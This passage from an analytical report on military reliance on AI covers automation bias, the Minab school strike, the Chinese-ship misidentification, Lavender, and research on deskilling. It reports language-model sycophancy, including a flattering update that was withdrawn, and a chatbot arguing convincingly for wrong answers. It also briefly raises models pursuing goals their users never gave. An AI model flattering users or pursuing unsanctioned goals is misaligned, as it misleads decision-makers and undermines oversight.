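The second experiment added time pressure. An accurate chatbot offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one still reduced their accuracy. This supports using AI when a decision can't wait, if the AI is accurate enough. The experiment did not establish Shaw and Nave's hypothesis that time pressure makes people surrender more often. In the third experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not eliminate the pattern either.

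Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to. But participants had all the information they needed to solve the puzzles, whereas even a very clever intelligence officer may have no way to check a chatbot's account of a foreign general's intentions.

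### Fluent, agreeable and persuasive advice

An older decision aid might display "launcher, 72 per cent". A language model can write three well-organised paragraphs explaining why the vehicle is a launcher, and they may read just as well when the vehicle is actually a timber lorry. Confident prose plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, so their first experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

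Explanations can also help if they give the reader something to check. For example, an analyst can check "the vehicle has eight wheels and a raised tube" against the photograph, but "the overall pattern is consistent with a launcher" is too vague to check that way. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow.

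Language models can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to be told they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a convoy is preparing to attack. She tells a chatbot what she suspects, and it agrees. If the chatbot agrees with users 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 10 per cent when they are wrong, she should now put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent. If it still agrees 90 per cent of the time when they are right but 60 per cent when they are wrong, she should put the chance at only 60 per cent. The conversation may look the same in both cases, so she can't tell from one reply which figure to use. She could learn more by asking for the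 best evidence on each side without revealing what she thinks.

Experiments like the one at West Point may also miss the effects of sycophancy, because they count how often people change their minds. An analyst who takes a chatbot's agreement as confirmation becomes too sure of her original answer but doesn't change it, so the experiment would record no automation bias.

A model's ability to persuade matters more when it does disagree with the user. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. In the study by Berger and colleagues, people accepted only 34 per cent of the correct AI advice that contradicted them, and 20 per cent of the wrong advice. If the AI were right in 700 of 1,000 disagreements, and better arguments raised both rates by 20 percentage points, people would correct 378 of their mistakes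 instead of 238, but would abandon 120 right answers instead of 60. The 60 extra errors would outweigh the 140 extra corrections if an error did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correction prevented.

A model that persuaded people only when it was right would avoid this trade-off, but nothing guarantees that a model will argue less convincingly for wrong answers than for right ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot argued for wrong answers when instructed to, and most people who consulted it accepted them.

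### What the crew of the USS Vincennes saw

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain fired on it about seven minutes after take-off.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, but the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a more complicated account. The ship's recorded data showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily within a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported it was descending towards them, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. He may have picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed there.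 The inquiry concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

The crew did act against much of what their system showed, but Aegis displayed altitude, speed and codes, and the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. According to the inquiry, no machine advised them that it was an airliner, so they had no such advice to reject. They seem to have misread or misremembered the data rather than distrusted the computer. Teaching a crew to trust its computer does little good if they believe it is showing them a diving fighter. A display that clearly showed the aircraft was climbing might have helped more.

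Automation can also cause the mistake. In the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, errors by an automated identification system contributed to three deaths. A modern AI system on the Vincennes might have given the captain a direct warning that the aircraft was probably an airliner. He would then have had perhaps a minute or two to weigh that warning against reports of an attack from several of his own crew.

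## What do the cases from Gaza and the Iran war show?

After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy published an inquiry that drew on the ship's own recorded data. No comparable inquiry is public for three recent cases that critics of military AI often cite: the American strike on a school in Minab, the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, and Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. Satellite images and lists of the dead document part of the Minab case. Almost all the other public evidence comes from officials and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

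### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website, Livingstone notes. Anyone who looked at a recent image or searched online could have learned that the building was a school.

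The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that one American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In July 2026 Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter why the school had stayed on the list for years after the warning.

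The databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed checking, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Sofokleous10's *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια* (2026) reports that a senior officer had to approve any such site before it could go on the strike list. Both articles retell a CNN story from 7 July, in which three unnamed sources said senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason.

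*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but it can miss changes in how a building is used, such as its conversion into a school.

Officers also had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, according to The New Indian Express's retelling of a Bloomberg investigation from September. That fits General Caine's account of long planning if staff had built much of the list well before and then rushed the final check.

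The school still passed through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that the site was military remained high throughout. If each of five reviewers had an even chance of spotting a wrong label and judged independently, all five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. They would miss it every time if they all took the label from the same database entry and none looked at a recent photograph. An optional process called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

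### The missing civilian-protection staff

Staff in the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme might have started from different evidence. The Pentagon built up the programme from 2022, with around 200 people. Their work included mapping where civilians live and gather, and updating the no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. About 90 per cent of the programme has gone since Hegseth took over, former personnel told ProPublica, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. The command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. According to The New Indian Express, no member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is not publicly known whether the school was on the no-strike list.

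Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets properly in a few days either, but the former staff say their work would have begun months earlier, when the order came to plan a campaign. Over three months, each member of a team of ten would have had to check fewer than two targets per working day, which would have left enough time to look at a recent satellite image of each. The former staff have an interest in saying their programme would have helped. Its critics had argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight would make commanders hesitate.

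### The strike and the investigation

At least two missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February, while teachers were sending children home because the war had started. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a total of 156, replacing the earlier Iranian figure of 168.

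Other counts are higher. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities for at least 175 deaths, and *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cites state media for at least 168 children and 14 teachers. The figure for children may have come from mistaking the earlier total of 168 for a count of children alone. Airwars' figure is the best supported because it counts names that researchers compared across dozens of sources.

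President Trump at first blamed Iran. By mid-March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame in July, though Trump said that month that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible".

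Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a general from outside Central Command led the full investigation and submitted his findings in April. Cohen's sources complained that nobody had ordered the usual last stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, because it needed to be independent of any agency involved in the strike. That is reasonable, since that agency had supplied the outdated data, but it doesn't explain why the findings remained secret.

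In October, unnamed sources said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was no news of its release as of early December. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send Congress the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

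### What part did Maven play?

According to Bloomberg, the investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some personnel had expected Maven to detect stale or inconsistent information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

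Others blame people and databases. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans had fed Maven outdated data, Livingstone reports. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the Pentagon is at fault for how it chooses targets and for scrapping safeguards. She also thinks AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and adds false confidence.

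These views can be reconciled. Maven may have worked as designed and still contributed, if officers skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. That would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission. The remedy would simply be to tell the officers what Maven did not check.

Commanders reportedly bypassed the software's warnings to recheck targets, which is closer to algorithm aversion and is not evidence of automation bias. They may have had a reason, because a warning attached to most of the files gives little help in finding the wrong one. Even so, checking might not have taken long. If, say, 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and each needed half an hour with recent images, 30 analysts could have finished in ten hours.

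It is also unknown whether Maven proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March and had not received an official explanation when Livingstone wrote later that month. The building could have been added to the target list without AI suggesting it, because the database already described it as a military facility. On the public evidence, poor data and commanders' choices explain most of what happened at Minab, and over-reliance on Maven is a plausible further cause.

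Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that could disqualify it. To catch an error like the one at Minab, they would have to search beyond the main database, for example in the tool that held the 2019 note. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. If such a comparison wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, staff would have only 50 false alarms to check. But a commander in a hurry could override these alerts as easily as the old ones.

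Central Command has not said publicly whether an officer must now resolve a warning before approving a strike. Its head, Admiral Cooper, told Congress that the command was working on reducing civilian harm, and it then held a symposium on the subject in October.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources. According to Ynet's account of the CNN story, armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

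The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who gave the chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The system combined public sources with intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers trust the standard format because they expect that a trained person has weighed its contents, and an analyst who has to write out the evidence may notice how thin it is. Here the analyst could produce a report in that format without weighing the evidence or writing it out. An officer who had received the chatbot's raw answer would probably have asked where it came from.

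Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, recognised this type of failure. She told Keating (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026) that bad intelligence officers never explained how uncertain their sources were, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

Keating thinks the case appears to be textbook automation bias. He is probably right, but CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, a careful analyst without AI might have made the same mistake. If it listed refrigerators, the analyst gave the chatbot far more weight than it deserved. One source called the report "entirely false", but outsiders have only the sources'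 word for that. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The late check shows that people can catch this kind of error, but not how often they do. A false report that leads to an armed boarding party attracts attention, but one that only makes an officer slightly more suspicious of a shipping company may never be discovered. One of CNN's sources said the case was not isolated. Officials also told CNN that the military and intelligence agencies had no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

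### Lavender and the accepted error rate

The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published its account of Lavender in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. Early in the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. Some officers described their role as a "rubber stamp". One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

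At that speed, a single officer could go through 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 of the people on the list were not militants. Checking that a target was male would remove the women whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The two sides disagree about what officers did before they approved a name, and no outsider has seen records that could settle the question.

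Later reporting gives more weight to the orders officers received. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, on the day of the Hamas attack in October 2023, Israel's military leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. The limits in earlier wars were usually much lower. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin likewise attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders accepted.

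A rule about bystanders can matter much more than the accuracy of the list. Suppose officers carry out 100 strikes, ten of them against the wrong man, and each strike also kills three bystanders. The strikes kill 310 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 40 of those civilians, but the other 270 would still die.

If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and chose to act on the list anyway, they were accepting the software's mistakes as a matter of policy, not overestimating its accuracy through automation bias. The same is true of an officer who approved names quickly under their orders. Automation bias becomes a better explanation if the list got worse and people trusted it as much as before. Some of +972's sources warned of this, saying that the army sometimes lowered the score needed to mark someone and that a broader definition of a militant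 brought in police and civil defence workers. The 90 per cent accuracy figure would then no longer have applied.

### What would have happened without AI?

Something very like Minab happened without AI in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. Its director, George Tenet, later told Congress that the databases used to check targets still had the embassy at an address it had left in 1996, and that the review process had missed the mistake. One intelligence officer had doubted that it was the right building, but the strike went ahead. Crootof adds that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

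A staff without Maven might therefore have bombed the school too. The strongest reason to doubt this is the size of the target list. If one target in 500 is really a school or a clinic, a staff that can prepare only 250 targets for the first day has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one, while a staff that prepares 1,000 has about an 86 per cent chance. But the school was beside a naval base, so it might well have been among the first 250.

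The case of the Chinese ship also has a precedent. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Intelligence officers could therefore be wrong about a Chinese cargo before chatbots existed, but the reported error in 2026 began with a chatbot's answer, and that report would probably not have existed without it. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of AI introducing the mistake, even though the public knows least about what the ship was carrying.

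The military was also better placed to catch that error than the one at Minab. The boarding was a single operation that obviously risked a clash with China, so senior officials had good reason to reread the report behind it. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets, and nothing about its entry looked unusual.

In Gaza, Lavender mainly increased the number of names on the army's target list. According to +972's sources, the army had previously approved strikes on individuals in their homes only for senior commanders, partly because officers had to examine each person's record by hand. If that took an analyst one working day per person, 100 analysts would have needed more than a year to produce 37,000 names. Without Lavender, the army could still have chosen to risk 20 civilians in a strike, but it would have had far fewer people to strike.

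## Does relying on AI weaken human skill and judgement?

An analyst who approves a wrong label after a year of working with AI may have lost the skill to spot the mistake. This loss through lack of practice is called skill decay. A recruit who has used AI since her first day may never have gained the skill, a problem known in medical education as "never-skilling", according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). An analyst may also have the skill but not use it, because the software is usually right and her attention has drifted. This disengagement resembles momentary over-trust, but it can continue after someone switches the AI off.

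A disengaged analyst, an analyst whose skill has decayed and a recruit who never learned the skill can all make the same wrong approval. Taking the AI away for a few weeks would help to tell them apart. The disengaged analyst should recover as soon as she starts paying attention, the one whose skill has decayed should improve with practice, and the recruit would need teaching from the beginning.

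### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. It deals mainly with industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over if it failed.

An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the expert may handle the plant like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the plant, but someone who takes over in an emergency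 doesn't have that time.

Better automation makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst's software processes 50 images a day and passes her the one in ten that it can't classify. She gets five hard cases a day. If an improved version passes her only one in 1,000, she gets about one a month, and it is probably harder than any of the old five. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

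Bainbridge also considered computers that only give advice, such as decision-support systems. She wrote that people who follow advice get no practice at thinking and react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves. She reasoned from earlier studies and did not measure how quickly these effects develop.

### Pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand. Flying by hand during the arrival, they strayed from 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

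The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they navigated without the flight management computer, seven of the 16 misplaced the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors. None of the pilots said they ever practised this kind of navigation.

The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter, left the cockpit's other altimeters working, and secretly disabled the alerts that would have reported the fault. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the researchers saw only 11 check another altimeter. Twelve pilots, including seven of those 11, strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Most pilots eventually diagnosed the fault, so they had not lost the skill altogether, but many used it too late.

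The study can't show that these pilots got worse, because nobody had tested them before they began flying automated aircraft. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides some of the missing evidence. Its researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. They kept most of their ability to read instruments and move the controls, but became significantly worse at cognitive tasks, such as remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

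That is bad news for intelligence agencies, because analysts have to keep track of a changing situation and recognise when a source looks wrong. These abilities are much closer to the skills that faded than to hand-eye skills, which analysis barely uses.

Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the computer does. In their experiment, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. That fits their idea, but the same pilots might have been careless without automation too.

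### Endoscopists in Poland

The most widely discussed evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

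Before AI was introduced, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

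Disengagement is a more plausible explanation than skill decay. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. Skill decay is unlikely because the doctors had been qualified for an average of almost 28 years and, in the second period, still did about four-fifths as many examinations without AI as before.

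The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Doctors may also have hurried because they had more patients, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

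The results from days with AI strengthen this doubt. In 20 randomised trials, software of this kind raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Either they had become less attentive even with AI, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. Without AI, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) that doctors found per examination did not change.

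Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. His caution seems right. The study doesn't establish that AI makes experts worse, but it is a good reason to run a randomised trial.

### Learning a task with AI

The evidence on learning comes from randomised experiments, so it is stronger on cause, but it covers minutes rather than careers.

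Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 50 per cent and the others about 65 per cent, according to The Decoder. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

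The quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the concepts behind it. These are the skills a person needs to supervise code that AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who delegated the coding to it scored 39 per cent on average, while those who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood the code scored 86 per cent. But the 26 people in the AI group followed six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

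*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. The first probably exaggerated the harm from using AI, because it was better at excluding weak participants from the group without AI. The second fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. In that experiment, people worked on fraction problems for about ten minutes, some with a chatbot that already had the answers, and then everyone did three more problems without it. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 77 per cent. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the others. They also skipped 8 per cent of the questions, while the others skipped 1 per cent.

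In the fractions experiment, most people with the chatbot said they mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who worked alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People requested help more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was removed.

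Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so some of the people in Liu's experiments must have stopped trying, while others missed practice that would have improved their scores. Their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so they had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over years of use.

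### What junior analysts learn from routine work

No published study appears to have examined whether intelligence analysts or military officers lose skills, or fail to develop them, through working with AI. The West Point experiment measured how cadets responded to advice on single decisions, not how their abilities changed over time. The best available evidence comes from doctors, pilots and programmers, who all get clearer feedback than most analysts do.

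Relying on AI could also weaken the skills of an institution's future staff. A junior analyst who labels thousands of ordinary lorries learns what they look like, and may later notice an unusual one. If software does that work, the agency gets its labels sooner but may have fewer people who could become good senior analysts. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in 1983, that former manual operators were running automated plants using skills their successors would not have. The operators who caught unworkable AI plans at Nellis were experienced, and most had presumably learned to plan without AI.

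A shortage of senior people would take years to appear. Suppose an agency hires 20 junior analysts a year, a quarter of them become senior after eight years, and seniors serve for 15 years. It therefore has 75 seniors. AI then takes over enough junior work that the agency hires only eight people a year. For eight years the number of seniors stays the same, because analysts hired before the cut are still becoming senior. After that, two new seniors a year replace the five who leave. If the agency notices when it is down to 60 seniors and starts hiring 20 people a year again, the number will fall to 36 before the first of those recruits become senior.

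Keeping the junior posts won't help if recruits only approve what the software produces. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and linked them to supervised contests that ban AI. Yao points out that programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same work as those who use it to support practice, but have different skills. The results are consistent with the supervised contests selecting people who had actually learned. A manager who sees only good AI-assisted reports from two recruits can't tell which of them could have written one alone.

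*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption has the same limitation, because it shows much more about how people use the skills they already have than about whether newcomers are developing theirs. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Some junior work is also drudgery that teaches little, and a recruit who spends less time on it could start on difficult cases earlier.

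### Does command intuition erode?

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026), an article in the Defence Horizon Journal, extends the concern to commanders. It starts from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. Commanders develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that if commanders routinely accept an AI system's recommendations, they get less practice in independent judgement, so the ability weakens in serving commanders and fails to develop in their successors.

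Nobody appears to have tested this argument by comparing the judgement of commanders who trained with and without AI. The premise that such judgement needs practice is reasonable, and evidence from pilots supports it. The claim that commanders will habitually defer to AI is weaker. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong, but cadets at West Point followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time.

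Even without AI, most officers get very little practice at commanding in war. They learn from exercises and military history, and rarely find out whether a different decision would have worked better, so they can become confident in their intuition without it becoming accurate. An AI opponent that let an officer fight the same battle 50 times might develop her judgement faster than a few large exercises would, if the simulation were realistic enough.

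### Skills that people gave up safely

People have benefited from handing many skills to machines. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. Pilots who can no longer set the angle by hand have therefore lost no useful skill.

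Even a real loss of unaided skill can be worth accepting. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before she starts using AI. Her rate then rises by 8.1 percentage points when the AI is on, as the randomised trials suggest, but falls to 22.4 per cent when it is off. She will find adenomas in more patients overall than before if the AI is on for at least 43 per cent of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues question the 8.1-point gain. If doctors in the trials also became less attentive without AI, the trials exaggerated how much it helps.

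AI can also teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made them complete the reasoning steps themselves. An agency could use old cases with known answers to build a similar tutor for analysts. A recruit could judge 200 images in a morning and immediately learn which ones she got wrong, whereas on the job she might never find out.

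### Which skills are worth keeping?

An institution can't keep every skill in practice, and shouldn't try. A reasonable test for which skills to maintain is whether people need them to notice that the AI system has failed, to take over from it, or to decide what the goal should be.

Noticing a failure sometimes takes much less skill than doing the task. A navigator can see that a computed route crosses a minefield without being able to calculate a better one. But a person who checks an intelligence assessment may need most of the skill it takes to write one. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who delegate a task learn less of what they need to check it. Everyone who relies on the system's output needs to be able to notice failures, because a failure that nobody notices will not reach the experts.

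People must be able to take over from an automated system only if its work can't wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can stop simply and cheaply, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. An office that produces routine maps can probably wait two days for its software to return. A headquarters tracking a mobile launcher can't, so some of its staff must be able to plot sightings and plan a strike by hand. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigation by the stars in 1998, then brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern about attacks on GPS.

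Deciding on the goal takes a different skill from predicting whether a strike will work. Software may estimate that a strike has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, but the commander must still decide whether destroying it matters more than finding the depot that supplies it, and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Officers may learn to make these choices partly by drafting options themselves and working out the trade-offs of each. If so, an officer who has only chosen from an AI system's ranked list of strikes would have had little practice in considering whether to strike at all.

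## What new vulnerabilities does dependence on AI create?

An institution that depends on an AI system can be harmed even if its staff are skilled and careful. The supplier may stop providing the system, or an opponent may feed it false information. If many agencies rely on one model, they may all make the same mistake. The model may also pursue goals its users never gave it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

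The Pentagon's loss of Claude in 2026 is the best-documented case of lost supply. Anthropic claimed in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) to have been the first frontier AI developer on the US government's classified networks, which it had served since June 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, recalled a "whoa moment" among its leaders when he told Hegseth how dependent the Pentagon might be on one software provider.

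The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes many of the documents from both sides. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

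Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and made it formal on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to exclude a company from supplying its sensitive systems, and Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

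Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that its leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

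Fortune (2026) quoted the Pentagon's public position that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. This argument is serious whatever one thinks of the two bans, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. Lawyers could disagree about whether a gun that fires automatically at approaching boats counts as autonomous warfare, and nobody would want to settle that question during an attack.

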